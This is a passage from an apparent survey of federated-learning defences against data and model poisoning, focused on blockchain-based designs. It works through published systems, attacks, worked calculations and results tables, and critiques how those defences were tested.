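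The researchers took the threshold of 8 points from the logs of an earlier run with the same set-up, in which they knew which devices were malicious. Real validators would not have that information. Each simulated validator also had the entire MNIST test set, which made its accuracy measurements unusually reliable.

VBFL also uses the rewards to choose whose block to accept, because a malicious block writer could forge votes. Devices earn most of their rewards by training, and VBFL takes the block from whichever of the three block writers has earned the most so far. In three runs, it never chose a malicious device's block. When the writers instead raced to solve a computing puzzle, as in Bitcoin, malicious devices won 6 rounds in one run and 10 in another.

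### Voting with deposits

*Defending Against Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning with Blockchain* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes a system in which a tenth of the clients train in each round and the rest vote. Each voter uses its own private data to test the average of all the updates, rather than each update separately. The voter accepts the average if its score is at least 95% of the previous round's. If the previous score was 90%, the voter accepts any score of 85.5% or higher.

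If a majority accepts the average, it becomes the new global model. Otherwise the system discards the average, and every client that trained in that round loses a deposit. Voters also put down deposits, and voters in the minority lose theirs to the majority. A client that can no longer pay a deposit has to leave for good.

Honest clients therefore lose deposits when malicious ones spoil their round. Suppose 5 of 50 clients train in each round, and the voters reject the average whenever at least two of the five are malicious. If 10% of all clients are malicious, a malicious client loses its deposit in 30% of the rounds in which it trains, and an honest client in 5%. If 40% are malicious, a malicious client loses its deposit in 87% of those rounds, and an honest client in 54%. Malicious clients still run out of tokens sooner, but many honest ones may run out too. Dong and colleagues found that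 when many clients were malicious, honest clients survived for less time if deposits were large.

They tested the system with 50 clients, each starting with 64 tokens. Malicious clients trained on wrong labels while keeping their weights close to the last global model. One task was to predict loan defaults from Lending Club records, with IID data. The other was to recognise ten diseases in chest X-rays from ChestX-ray14, with non-IID data. The table shows accuracy for loans and ROC-AUC for X-rays, averaged over five runs. A ROC-AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

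| Malicious clients | Loans, plain averaging | Loans, voting and deposits | X-rays, plain averaging | X-rays, voting and deposits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 96.3% | 96.5% | 0.677 | 0.683 |
| 20% | 94.6% | 96.9% | 0.640 | 0.688 |
| 30% | 80.1% | 95.2% | 0.594 | 0.676 |
| 40% | 70.9% | 95.5% | 0.483 | 0.673 |

Without an attack, plain averaging reached 97.5% on loans and 0.695 on X-rays. Voting and deposits made little difference when 10% of clients were malicious, but prevented most of the damage at 30% and 40%. A server that collected the same votes and removed the same clients would presumably have done as well, but Dong and colleagues did not test one.

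The vote can miss a backdoor because it measures ordinary accuracy, which a backdoor hardly changes. Dong and colleagues explicitly assume that attackers want to lower the model's performance. The vote can also miss gradual damage because it compares each round only with the one before. A model that loses 5% of its score in every round passes every vote, but loses about 40% over ten rounds.

The main experiments also assume that malicious clients vote honestly. Dong and colleagues justify this with a proof that a dishonest voter loses an average of about 0.31 of its deposit per vote, assuming every share of malicious voters from none to all is equally likely. In a separate simulation where all training clients were honest, dishonest voters ran out of tokens within about 40 rounds. However, the proof covers only token losses, and an attacker may care more about something else.

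### When does an attack pay?

Suppose an attack earns the attacker $G$ if nobody detects it and costs the deposit $S$ if the validators catch it, which happens with probability $p$. The attack pays on average if

$$(1-p)\,G>p\,S$$

With $p=0.4$ and $S=10$, the expected loss is 4. If a successful attack gains 5, the expected gain is 0.6 × 5 = 3, so the attack is unprofitable. It becomes profitable if the gain is 7, because the expected gain is then 0.6 × 7 = 4.2.

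The deposit can be much smaller if the validators' test catches more attacks. To deter an attack with a gain of 7, the deposit has to be at least 28 if the validators catch 20% of attacks, 10.5 if they catch 40%, and 1.75 if they catch 80%.

Large deposits also burden honest clients. If the test wrongly rejects one honest update in ten, a deposit of 28 costs an honest client 2.8 per round on average. Unless the system pays more than that for an accepted update, honest clients lose money by taking part.

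Whoever sets the deposit also has to guess $G$, because the system cannot observe gains made outside it. A rival company might pay someone to ruin the model, or an attacker might poison a loan model to get a $20,000 loan and never repay it. With a 40% chance of detection, deterring that attacker would require a deposit of $30,000. Dong and colleagues suggest linking tokens to real money. This would make attacks more expensive, but the attacker's potential gain would still be unknown.

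### FIDELIS: electing a detector

In *FIDELIS* (Carney, Dagher and colleagues, 2025), the clients elect a detector, called the judge model, and use it to vote on each update. To build a candidate, each client trains the initial model on a public dataset and records how the gradients behave. The client calculates nine statistics for each batch, such as the mean and the range, and summarises each statistic over the run with five numbers, which gives 45 numbers per run. It then trains its candidate, an isolation forest, on the numbers from several runs.

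An isolation forest cuts the data at random points until every example is separated from the rest. Unusual examples need fewer cuts, so the forest treats examples that it isolates quickly as anomalies. For the values 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 9.0, the first random cut between the lowest and highest values has a 97.5% chance of separating 9.0 from the others.

The clients test all the candidate judges on clean public data and vote for those that correctly find nothing wrong. They encrypt their votes, add up the encrypted votes and decrypt only the totals, so no one can adjust a vote after seeing the others. The candidate with the most votes becomes the judge. Each client then runs every update through the judge, and the system averages the updates that more than half of the clients accept.

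The election has a serious weakness. A judge that accepts everything would get a perfect score on a test that uses only clean data, so a malicious client could submit one and tie for the top score. Testing the candidates on poisoned examples as well would expose such a judge.

The experiments used the Cats vs. Dogs image collection, with 50, 100 or 150 clients. Malicious clients poisoned 35% of their data by relabelling dogs as cats. When a quarter of the clients were malicious, the judge caught about 95–100% of malicious updates from the sixth epoch on. Its F1 score, which also falls when it rejects honest updates, was mostly 70–75%. If 25 of 100 clients are malicious and the judge catches them all, that score means it also rejects updates from about 17 to 21 of the 75 honest clients.

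The global model's accuracy stayed above 98% when up to 35% of clients were malicious. It is unclear how much of this is due to FIDELIS, because Carney and colleagues report no results for plain averaging or any other defence. The attack was also fairly mild, and the clients started from a network already trained to recognise images. The researchers also didn't test the same judge on an ordinary server. All honest clients run the same judge on the same data, so their vote guards against dishonest clients but can't correct the judge's mistakes.

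### Resilient Federated Chain: competing groups

A different approach is to train several models at once and keep the best. In proof of federated learning, an earlier design, the clients work in separate groups called pools. Each pool averages its own clients' updates, and the pool whose model is most accurate on public validation data adds its model to the blockchain. All pools start the next round from that model. If an attacker poisons one pool, that pool's model will probably not be the most accurate, and so will not be added.

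*Resilient Federated Chain* (García-Márquez, Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues, 2026) extends this design. It lets each pool use a robust aggregation rule such as Krum, and lets the system choose the winner by a measure other than accuracy, such as the loss.

The experiments used 200 clients for each of three image collections (CIFAR-10, Fashion MNIST and EMNIST). They also used CelebA-S, where the task is to recognise whether a celebrity is smiling and each client holds pictures of one person. In each round, 75 clients took part. Either one pool or every pool contained at least one malicious client, which flipped labels and magnified its updates. The table shows accuracy averaged over the last ten rounds, with the winning pool chosen by loss.

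| Method | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, one pool attacked | CIFAR-10, all pools attacked | CelebA-S, no attack | CelebA-S, one pool attacked | CelebA-S, all pools attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging, no pools | 97% | 12% | 12% | 93% | 47% | 39% |
| Plain averaging in pools | 96% | 96% | 20% | 93% | 92% | 49% |
| Krum, no pools | 83% | 83% | 84% | 92% | 87% | 86% |
| Krum in pools | 84% | 84% | 84% | 92% | 88% | 88% |

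When the attacker reached only one pool, plain averaging in pools did best, because the system could discard the poisoned model without the loss of accuracy that Krum causes. When the attacker reached every pool, the system had no clean model to choose, and only Krum kept the accuracy high. Adding pools to Krum raised accuracy by two points at most. An attacker with clients spread across a large system would probably reach every pool, unless the system could keep those clients in the same pool.

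Of these experiments, this one comes closest to a comparison with and without a blockchain, because it tests Krum both on an ordinary server and in the blockchain system. But only the blockchain version divides clients into competing pools. An ordinary server could also do this and keep the best model, so the results show the value of competing pools, not of the ledger.

The backdoor results are harder to interpret. When every pool was attacked on EMNIST's handwritten digits, accuracy on the backdoor task was 98% with plain averaging in the pools and 78% with Krum. García-Márquez and colleagues still count Krum's result as a successful defence because the average loss on the backdoor task was high, at 10.6. They suggest that the model gave the attacker's chosen answer but with low confidence. Low confidence can't explain a loss that high, because with ten classes the loss is at most about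 2.3 when the model gives the attacker's answer. The high loss must come from inputs on which the backdoor failed. Unless many of the test images had no trigger, the backdoor still worked about 78% of the time, which is dangerous.

### Secured-FL: checking identity, then filtering

*Secured-FL* (Yakubu, Jamail and colleagues, 2026) uses the blockchain mainly to control who may take part. A smart contract checks that a client is registered and gives it a token, which the client must attach to its update. This keeps out unregistered fake clients, but a phone infected with malware after it registered still gets a token.

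The system then groups similar updates into clusters to look for poisoning. It removes outlying updates, then outlying clusters, and averages the centres of the remaining clusters. This limits the effect of identical malicious updates that the filter misses. If 30 of 100 updates were malicious and fell into one of ten clusters, they would count for 10% of the result instead of 30%. A central server still manages the training, so the design still has a single point of failure.

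Yakubu and colleagues tested Secured-FL on about 35,000 records of normal and malicious network traffic, with 100 to 500 clients, of which 10–50% were malicious. Its accuracy was 6 to 12 percentage points higher than that of PPSS, another blockchain-based system. Because both systems use a blockchain, the comparison does not measure what a blockchain contributes.

When Yakubu and colleagues switched off the clustering, accuracy fell significantly, and they found that checking identities on the blockchain did not protect well enough against poisoning alone. This supports the view that the clustering filter detects the poisoned updates. They did not report a test with clustering but no blockchain, which would have shown whether the ledger improves accuracy. They also describe their dataset as still under development and note that colluding validators remain a threat.

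### Reputation on a ledger

A client loses its deposit for one bad update, while its reputation score summarises its behaviour over many rounds. If the score is on a ledger, the organiser of one task can use what other organisers learned about a client, and nobody can secretly improve a friend's score. The system can then choose clients with high scores for later tasks.

R2CFL lowers reputations faster than it raises them. After each task it sets a client's reputation to

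$$R_{\text{new}}=aR+(1-a)L$$

where $R$ is the old reputation, $L$ is the score from the latest task, and $a$ is smaller after a bad result than after a good one. Suppose $a$ is 0.9 after a good result and 0.6 after a bad one, and a client's reputation is 0.8. A task score of 0.9 raises it only to 0.81, but a score of 0.2 lowers it to 0.56. A client that wants to build up trust before attacking therefore has to work for a long time for something it can lose quickly.

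This works only if the filter detects the attack. Bouchiha and Blanc compared several filters in tests with 20 clients, 6 of them malicious, using the image datasets Fashion MNIST, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, which contains traffic signs. AutoDFL, an earlier reputation system, scores each update by how much it improves the model's accuracy. Under one backdoor attack on the traffic sign data, it caught only 18% of malicious updates, and the backdoor worked almost every time.

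The table shows results for a different backdoor attack on traffic signs, with IID data. DeepSight sorts updates into clusters. Nearest-neighbour mixing averages each update with similar ones before applying Multi-Krum. R2CFL's filter does the same but gradually gives more weight to clients with good reputations.

| Filter | Malicious updates rejected | Honest updates rejected | Average reputation, honest | Average reputation, malicious |
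|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSight | 0% | 0% | 0.97 | 0.76 |
| AutoDFL | 49% | 29% | 0.77 | 0.41 |
| Multi-Krum | 96% | 26% | 0.79 | 0.08 |
| Nearest-neighbour mixing | 96% | 24% | 0.80 | 0.08 |
| R2CFL's filter | 96% | 23% | 0.79 | 0.08 |

With DeepSight, malicious clients ended with a fairly high reputation of 0.76 because the filter never caught them. R2CFL's filter did barely better than the same mixing without reputations, so the scores added little to detection. Bouchiha and Blanc simulated the reputations from each filter's detection rates, so the scores necessarily reflected the filter's quality. The tests measured no effect of the blockchain, and R2CFL can also run on an ordinary server.

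Delaying the attack did not help the attacker much. On Fashion MNIST, R2CFL's filter caught 99% of malicious updates when the attack began immediately and 98% when it began in round 60. However, R2CFL and PoCQ both give new clients a neutral reputation score of 0.5, so a client whose score has fallen to 0.08 would gain by leaving and rejoining under another name, unless registration ties each account to a real device or organisation.

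The evidence for some reputation systems is much weaker. *Blockchain-Empowered Cyber-Secure Federated Learning for Trustworthy Edge Computing* (Moore, Imteaj and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that stores reputations in a smart contract. A committee of trusted clients scores each update, and the system uses the median score. The researchers tested it on NASA data about turbofan engines, adding random noise and outliers to imitate faulty devices. The model still converged, but they did not test the system against deliberate poisoning or compare it with another defence. Updates that an attacker has designed to look normal are harder to spot than random faults.

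## What does a blockchain not protect, and does adding reinforcement learning help?

An attacker who controls enough of a blockchain's validators can decide which updates are accepted. The ledger also can't show whether an update came from honest training, and it can't stop an attacker from jamming the radio links.

### When validators collude

Suppose the system draws seven validators for each vote, and four votes decide. If each validator is malicious with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of a malicious majority is

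$$\sum_{k=4}^{7}\binom{7}{k}p^k(1-p)^{7-k}$$

Attackers have a 3.3% chance of winning a majority of the validators when 20% of the candidates are malicious, and a 29% chance when 40% are. If the system draws new validators every round, the 3.3% chance per round becomes an 82% chance of winning at least one majority in 50 rounds.

Larger groups help as long as attackers are a minority of the candidates. With 21 validators and 11 votes needed, the chances fall to 0.1% and 17%, but three times as many validators have to check every update.

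A malicious majority can reject honest updates or approve poisoned ones. *PoCQ* describes a system designed to expose dishonest votes. The hash of the previous block determines which four to six participants check each client, so a client can't choose its own validators. Each client publishes the length of its update to each of the model's weight matrices, of which the network in the experiments has four. The validator divides each length by the median for the other updates it holds, and rejects the update if at least two of the four ratios fall outside 0.1 to 2.5. It also rejects an update that points against the median direction of the others.

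Validators publish the numbers behind each vote. Suppose the median lengths are 2, 1, 0.5 and 1.5, and a client's lengths are 2.4, 1.1, 0.6 and 1.2. The ratios of the client's lengths to the medians are 1.2, 1.1, 1.2 and 0.8, so the update passes the length test. If a validator still rejects the update for its length, anyone can repeat the calculation and see that the vote was false. The system then removes that validator permanently. The direction test is harder to check because it requires the updates themselves, which only the assigned validators receive. A client can challenge a vote against its own update, and the validator must then reveal the updates it used.

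In tests of *PoCQ* on non-IID medical images, 3, 6 or 9 of the 20 participants voted against every update they checked. The system removed all of them and no honest participants. Accuracy stayed between 75.8% and 76.8%, compared with 77.6% without an attack.

These tests covered only collusion to reject honest updates. Collusion to approve poisoned ones would probably be harder to expose. If a client reverses its update, all the lengths stay the same, so the published numbers look normal. Colluding validators could approve the update and publish a false measure of its direction. Under the rules, only a client whose update failed may challenge a vote, and an attacker whose poisoned update passed has no reason to challenge it.

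Removing dishonest validators can also increase the poisoners' share of the network. In another test with 20 participants, six voted dishonestly and four others sent updates crafted with Fang and colleagues' attack. The system removed the six dishonest voters but none of the poisoners, and it also suspended four honest participants. The four poisoners then made up 40% of active participants, up from 20%, and accuracy fell to 67.7%.

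Even honest validators miss many carefully crafted updates. *PoCQ* reports that, with four poisoners among the 20 participants, the system kept out over 90% of noisy or reversed updates, but only 7.5% of those from the attack of Fang and colleagues, 5% of those from Min-Max and none of those from *A Little Is Enough*. The *A Little Is Enough* updates agreed with the median direction more closely than honest ones did, with an average cosine of 0.69 compared with 0.23. They did little damage in this test, since even plain averaging kept 77.0% accuracy. When eight participants reversed their updates, the system's accuracy was still 77.6%, but it fell to 13.2% when half of the participants did so, because they could then reverse the median too and the system rejected 96% of honest updates.

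### What cryptographic proofs add

A ledger can show what each client sent, but someone still has to combine the updates correctly. A zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement about secret data is true without revealing the data, can establish that they did. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues, 2026) uses such proofs to check a server that filters updates before averaging them.

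Each client first publishes a commitment to every weight in its update on a record that nobody can alter, such as a blockchain. A commitment fixes a number without revealing it. In a simplified version, a client commits to a number $m$ by choosing a random number $o$ and publishing $7m+11o$. A client with $m=3$ and $o=4$ publishes 65, and one with $m=5$ and $o=2$ publishes 57. The two commitments add up to 122, which is also the commitment to the total, 8, with the random number 6. Anyone can therefore check a claimed total without seeing the individual numbers. Real commitments replace 7 and 11 with points on an elliptic curve, so that in practice a client can't find a different number that fits the same commitment.

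The server sees the updates themselves. It compares each one with the average of all updates and keeps those whose cosine similarity reaches a threshold $T$. Division and square roots are expensive to prove, so Lesaignoux and colleagues rewrite the condition without them. For an update $u$ of length 1 and an average $\bar w$, it becomes

$$\langle \bar w,u\rangle^2\ \ge\ T^2\,\|\bar w\|^2\qquad\text{and}\qquad \langle \bar w,u\rangle\ge 0$$

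Suppose $\bar w=(3,4)$, $u=(1,0)$ and $T=0.5$. The inner product is 3, and its square, 9, is more than 0.25 × 25 = 6.25, so the server accepts the update. The opposite update, (−1, 0), gives the same square but fails the second condition.

The server then proves that it calculated the similarities correctly, applied the threshold to every update and averaged exactly those that passed. It can't leave out an honest client without being detected, because anyone who checks the proof starts from the full list of commitments. The proof also hides which updates the server rejected, so attackers get less feedback for adjusting theirs.

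Lesaignoux and colleagues estimated the time needed for each round:

| Weights in the model | Clients | Seconds to generate the proof | Seconds to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 | 108 | 9 |
| 1 million | 100 | 147 | 86 |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 359 | 84 |
| 1 million | 1,000 | 1,803 | 842 |

In the largest case, generating the proofs for 30 rounds would take 15 hours. If the server might collude with clients, each client must also prove that it prepared its update correctly. Checking those proofs would add an estimated 28 minutes per round in the largest case. Lesaignoux and colleagues did measure the prototype, where the proofs took minutes to generate and check and filled hundreds of megabytes. They consider this acceptable for a few hospitals that train a model on scans, where collecting the data takes far longer.

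Restricting the filter to operations that need little computation to prove reduced accuracy only slightly. Across six attacks and three datasets, accuracy with the filter was on average 2.7 percentage points lower than in training without an attack. The average drop was 1.8 points with FLAegis (an earlier filter without proofs), 2.8 with the median and 4.1 with Krum.

An update trained on poisoned data can still pass the checks. Suppose a bank relabels some defaulted loans as "repaid" and then trains exactly as the rules require. The bank's commitment matches its update. If the update is also similar enough to the average, the server follows the rules by including it, and the proof is valid even though the update is harmful.

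Proof that the client did the training would not solve this either. *PoCQ* points out that FedPoP, a system that provides such proofs, can't distinguish training on genuine data from training on corrupted data. Detecting false labels would require independent evidence about the loans.

### Jamming the honest miners

In proof-of-work blockchains, participants called miners race to solve a computing puzzle, and the winner adds the next block. If there are two versions of the chain, miners accept the longer one, so attackers with most of the computing power can replace honest blocks with their own. *The Threat of Disruptive Jamming to Blockchain-Based Decentralized Federated Learning* (2024) shows how attackers could gain that majority by jamming radio signals instead of buying more computers.

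In the system the paper studies, each miner collects updates from nearby clients and other miners, averages them and puts the new global model in a block. A miner can compete to add its block to the chain only if it has received a minimum number of updates. The attackers are also miners, and they jam transmissions to honest miners so that some receive too few updates to compete.

Suppose the attackers' chain is $z$ blocks behind, their computing power is $q$ and that of the honest miners still in the race is $h$. If $h$ is larger than $q$, the chance that the attackers ever overtake the honest chain is

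$$\left(\frac{q}{h}\right)^{z+1}$$

Attackers with at least as much mining power as the honest miners are certain to overtake the honest chain eventually. If all miners have equal power, four attackers who are two blocks behind nine honest miners have a (4/9)³ chance, or 9%, of overtaking the chain. If jamming shuts out four honest miners, the chance rises to (4/5)³, or 51%. If it shuts out a fifth, only four honest miners remain, and the attackers are certain to succeed.

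The simulations placed 9 honest miners and 45 clients, or 16 miners and 80 clients, in an area of 100 by 100 metres. Without jamming, it took nine attackers to reach a 50% chance of success against nine honest miners, but with jamming, fewer were enough. The attack was easier when miners needed at least seven updates instead of three, because jammed miners fell short of the minimum more often. However, lowering the minimum gives each malicious update more weight, since one update makes up a third of an average of three but only a seventh of an average of seven.

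Blockchains whose validators vote instead of racing to add a block are also vulnerable to jamming if they count only the votes that arrive. If three of seven validators are malicious and they jam two honest ones, they hold three of the five remaining votes, which is a majority. Always requiring four votes prevents this, but then jamming one honest validator leaves the other three unable to approve anything on their own. Validators with wired connections avoid the problem, although their clients may still depend on radio.

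Switching frequencies offers limited protection because malicious miners take part in the system and may know its protocol. *The Threat of Disruptive Jamming to Blockchain-Based Decentralized Federated Learning* suggests looking for miners whose reception is much better than their neighbours', or who add more blocks than their computing power would explain, but it does not test either idea.

### Time, storage and privacy

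The time a blockchain adds depends mainly on how validators test the updates. In *PoCQ*'s experiments, local training took about 3.6 seconds per participant per round, and the blockchain protocol added 0.3 seconds, or 8%. Checking digital signatures took more than half of that added time. VBFL, the earlier voting system whose validators train models to test each update, added 1.6 seconds, or 45%.

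Reaching agreement takes longer over slower links and with more clients. *LiFeChain* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes a lightweight blockchain for clients that learn a series of tasks and keep some knowledge from each, so the model doesn't forget earlier ones. A committee of six servers filters and averages the updates. The researchers limited the links to 50 megabits per second, with a round-trip delay of 50 milliseconds, and tested two existing training methods, FedKNOW and FedWeIT. The table shows the time per round to filter the updates and confirm the blocks.

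| Clients | FedKNOW | FedWeIT |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5.7 seconds | 4.2 seconds |
| 60 | 9.8 seconds | 5.8 seconds |
| 100 | 13.4 seconds | 6.9 seconds |

Training took longer than this, so the delay is tolerable over a few dozen rounds, but at 13.4 seconds per round it adds up to 3.7 hours over 1,000 rounds.

Storage becomes a serious problem if the ledger holds whole models. With only 20 clients and ten tasks, such a ledger grew to more than 132 GB for FedKNOW and 211 GB for FedWeIT. LiFeChain takes up far less space because it stores hashes and short codes that help clients find related knowledge. But it saved only 0.6 MB and 3.5 MB compared with BEFL, which also keeps models off the ledger. Most of the saving therefore comes from moving the models off the ledger, and they still have to be stored elsewhere.

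LiFeChain's codes also speed up searches only when a lot of knowledge is stored. With 200 items, a search was up to 1.8 times as fast as comparing every item, but with few items it was slower.

In the tests by Chen and colleagues, the committee's filter kept only the half of the updates that most resembled the others. With 4 malicious clients among 20, it therefore discarded at least 6 honest updates in every round. Clients can demand a zero-knowledge proof that the committee averaged the chosen updates correctly, with each server proving a different part of the model. Chen and colleagues argue that this also exposes colluding servers, but their experiments included only one malicious server.

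Energy use depends partly on the consensus method. Proof of work uses electricity on puzzles that contribute nothing to training, which voting avoids.

Blockchains can also weaken privacy, because more parties see each update. Updates sent to an ordinary server can leak from one place, whereas the system in *PoCQ* shows each update to four to six validators. If each of five validators independently has a 2% chance of being compromised, the chance that at least one is compromised is 9.6%. A challenge exposes more, because the validator has to reveal several clients' updates.

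LiFeChain's codes could also reveal something about a client's model, so the committee calculates them with a secret number that clients don't have. An attacker who broke into one committee server could steal that number, and nobody could erase the codes already on the ledger.

### RL-DAA: learning the weights

Some systems combine a blockchain with reinforcement learning. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) designed one called RL-DAA for electronic health records (EHRs), and describe it in *Reinforcement Learning-Driven Adaptive Aggregation for Blockchain-Enabled Federated Learning in Secure EHR Management*. Validators, chosen by the size of their deposits, verify the clients' encrypted updates and store hashes on the ledger. Their voting works as long as fewer than a third of them are malicious. A coordinator then uses Q-learning to decide how much weight each client gets in the average.

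The **state** contains four values for each client: its past accuracy, the quality of its data, its computing capacity and a flag that an intrusion detector sets if the client looks abnormal. The **action** changes each client's weight by up to 0.1 in either direction. The coordinator then limits the weights to between 0 and 1 and rescales them to add up to 1.

Suppose three clients have weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and the detector flags the third. A sensible action would add 0.05 to each of the first two weights and subtract 0.1 from the third, giving 0.45, 0.35 and 0.2. After two more such rounds, the third client's weight would be zero.

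The **reward** is

$$r=0.6\,(1-\text{loss})-0.2\,\Delta\tau-0.2\sum_i f_i$$

where $\Delta\tau$ is the change in delay since the previous round and $f_i$ is 1 if the detector has flagged client $i$. Cai and colleagues say that the last term teaches the agent to give malicious clients less weight. But the term counts flagged clients, whatever their weights. If the detector flags 10 of 50 clients, the term subtracts 2 from the reward whether those clients have a large weight or none. The agent can learn to reduce their weights only through the effect on the loss.

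The agent also has very little time to learn, because the experiments lasted only 20 rounds. Even if it could only lower, keep or raise each client's weight, 50 clients would give 3⁵⁰, or about 7 × 10²³, possible actions. Cai and colleagues prove that the method eventually finds the best policy, but guarantees for Q-learning require the agent to try every action in every state repeatedly. A neural network could generalise from fewer attempts, but it is unclear from the paper whether the agent used a table or a network.

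#### Which part helps?

The tests used 50 simulated hospitals and devices, with 10,000 samples, and the results are averages of ten runs. The data came from CIFAR-10 photographs adapted to imitate health records and from an unnamed healthcare dataset. A fifth of the clients were malicious, but the paper doesn't specify what they sent.

To separate the two contributions, an ablation would test fixed and learned weights, each with and without a ledger, and leave everything else unchanged. Cai and colleagues didn't do this. The closest comparison uses four different systems from their results:

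| | No ledger | Ledger |
|---|---|---|
| Weights set by a fixed rule | 70.0% (plain averaging) | 72.0% (AMA) |
| Learned weights | 90.0% (FedDRL) | 93.2% (RL-DAA) |

AMA is the aggregation rule that RL-DAA replaces, and FedDRL uses reinforcement learning without a blockchain. In these results, learning the weights raised accuracy by 20 to 21 percentage points, and adding a ledger raised it by 2 to 3. This fits the view that a ledger does little to detect poisoning, but the four systems differ in other ways too. For example, RL-DAA's state includes the intrusion detector's flags, which AMA's weights don't use. A simple rule that gives flagged clients zero weight might work as well as the learned policy, but Cai and colleagues did not test one.

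The reported statistics also have problems. Cai and colleagues describe the rise from 72.0% to 93.2% as a 35% improvement, but it is 29%. They report an effect size (the difference divided by the typical variation between runs) of 1.10, but the standard deviations in their table, 0.4 and 0.6 points, give about 42.

The energy and delay results are also surprising, because RL-DAA adds encryption, voting and Q-learning. It used 45 kWh in total and had an average delay of 1.76 seconds, whereas plain averaging without a blockchain used 75 kWh and had a delay of 3.5 seconds. RL-DAA needed fewer rounds to reach its final accuracy, which could reduce the total energy if training stopped early. Cai and colleagues attribute the shorter delay to the agent favouring fast clients, but giving a slow client less weight doesn't make its update arrive sooner. To shorten the delay, the server would have to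 stop waiting for that client, which the paper doesn't describe.

### Letting an agent run the blockchain

Reinforcement learning can also manage the blockchain itself. Chen and colleagues mention two such systems, SynergyMining and DRL-based Adaptive Sharding. Sharding divides the participants into groups that check different updates at the same time, and in both systems reinforcement learning balances the work. If one group takes ten seconds to check 100 updates, five equally fast groups can do it in two. The agent is meant to reduce a delay that the blockchain causes, so a gain in speed is not evidence of resistance to poisoning.

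Smaller groups are also easier for attackers to control. When 20% of candidates are malicious, a single group of 21 validators has a 0.1% chance of having a malicious majority. If the system splits them into three groups of seven, the chance that at least one group has a malicious majority is about 10%. An agent rewarded only for speed could therefore make collusion easier. To prevent this, its reward would have to include the risk of attackers controlling a group.

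Combining reinforcement learning with a blockchain also requires someone to run the agent. If a single coordinator runs it, as in RL-DAA, participants have to trust that coordinator to apply the learned policy honestly, so the ledger no longer removes the need for a trusted party. Validators could repeat the coordinator's calculation if the policy were on the ledger. They would also need the same random numbers, because RL-DAA initially picks a random action a tenth of the time. The hash of the previous block could supply these numbers.

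But a public policy would also help attackers who practise against a copy of the server, as in the learned attacks described earlier. If the policy is on the ledger, every malicious client can download it, including any changes the agent makes during training. A zero-knowledge proof could in principle show that the coordinator followed a secret policy, but proving a neural network's decisions would be much harder than proving the simple threshold that Lesaignoux and colleagues use.

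## How reliable is the evidence, and how large is the threat in practice?

Researchers who invent an attack or a defence usually also design the simulation that tests it, and their choices can change the result. *Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed how 50 leading papers tested defences against poisoning, and found six common weaknesses in the tests, each of which can make a defence look better than it is.

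| Weakness in the tests | Share of papers | How it flatters the defence |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits are the only dataset | about 30% | The task is so easy that many attacks do little harm anyway |
| Data are IID | about 50% | Honest updates are alike, so malicious ones stand out |
| Training uses a slow algorithm | about 40% | Attacks have more time to do damage, so the defence has more to prevent |
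| No large network of devices | 76% | Costs stay low, and every client takes part in every round |
| Attacks are simplistic, such as random noise or flipped labels | about 40% | No attacker tries to get round the defence |
| No results for individual clients | 96% | A good average can hide clients for whom the model works badly |

FedSGD trains slowly because clients take only one gradient step per round. In one example with MNIST, an attack lowered accuracy from 96% to 81% over 2,000 rounds of FedSGD. With federated averaging, training took 50 rounds and the same attack lowered accuracy only from 98% to 96%. Switching to federated averaging would therefore have prevented most of the 15-point loss, so a defence that did the same for FedSGD would be less impressive than it looked.

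### Three defences under harder tests

Khan and colleagues then retested three defences, mostly with 20% of clients malicious. With the first, the trimmed mean, Fang and colleagues' attack reduced accuracy by at most 2% on MNIST but by up to 50% on CIFAR-10 in tests that used federated averaging.

Uneven (non-IID) data also weakened the trimmed mean. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, making the data more uneven lowered accuracy from 88% to 86% without an attack, but from 80% to 59% with one. A stronger attack, which adapts its direction to the data in every round, lowered accuracy to 51%.

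Overall accuracy can hide such damage. Khan and colleagues removed 90% of the CIFAR-10 images in nine of the ten classes and attacked the trimmed mean again. Overall accuracy was 48%, higher than the 43% under attack with the full dataset. But the model recognised 64% of images in the class left intact and only about 23% in the others.

The second defence, FLDetector, predicts each client's next update:

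$$\hat g_t=g_{t-1}+H\,(w_t-w_{t-1})$$

Here $g_{t-1}$ is the client's previous update, $w_t$ is the current global model and $H$ estimates how updates change with the model. The server removes clients whose updates are far from the predictions over several rounds. Khan and colleagues designed an adaptive attack in which malicious clients calculate the same prediction and add a harmful vector to it. The vector's length equals the average prediction error, so if honest updates typically differ from their predictions by 0.5, the malicious ones do too.

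They tried this attack in 32 combinations of dataset, training algorithm and share of malicious clients. FLDetector missed at least some of these clients in 30 cases and all of them in 20. In one case on MNIST, it caught none of the malicious clients and removed 45% of the honest ones.

The attack may be harder in practice, because the attacker needs to know how far honest updates are from FLDetector's predictions of them. But even without this attack, FLDetector failed on FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten letters and digits in which each client holds one person's writing. With slight noise in the data, it missed every malicious client on FEMNIST but made no mistakes on MNIST.

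The third defence, FedRecover, repairs a poisoned model after the server has identified the malicious clients. It repeats the training without them, but estimates most of the honest updates from stored records instead of asking clients to calculate them again. On MNIST, this raised accuracy from 80% to 91%, almost the original 92%. On FEMNIST and CIFAR-10, the recovered accuracy was 11 and 19 points below the original.

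FedRecover also depends on accurate detection of malicious clients. When the detector misclassified 30% of honest clients and 30% of malicious ones on FEMNIST, the repaired model was 67% accurate, barely above the 66% of a poisoned model. In another comparison, FedRecover reached about 76% accuracy, while retraining from scratch with the honest clients reached about 80% with the same amount of communication.

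These tests cover only three defences, so they do not show how many of the 50 would fail. However, the survey found that many papers left out the conditions under which these three did badly.

### One benchmark for many defences

Defences are hard to compare across papers because each paper uses its own set-up. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge"), tested 15 attacks against 17 defences in one framework. They used MNIST and CIFAR-10, with IID and non-IID versions of each, and two training algorithms, FedSGD and a form of federated averaging, giving 2,040 combinations.

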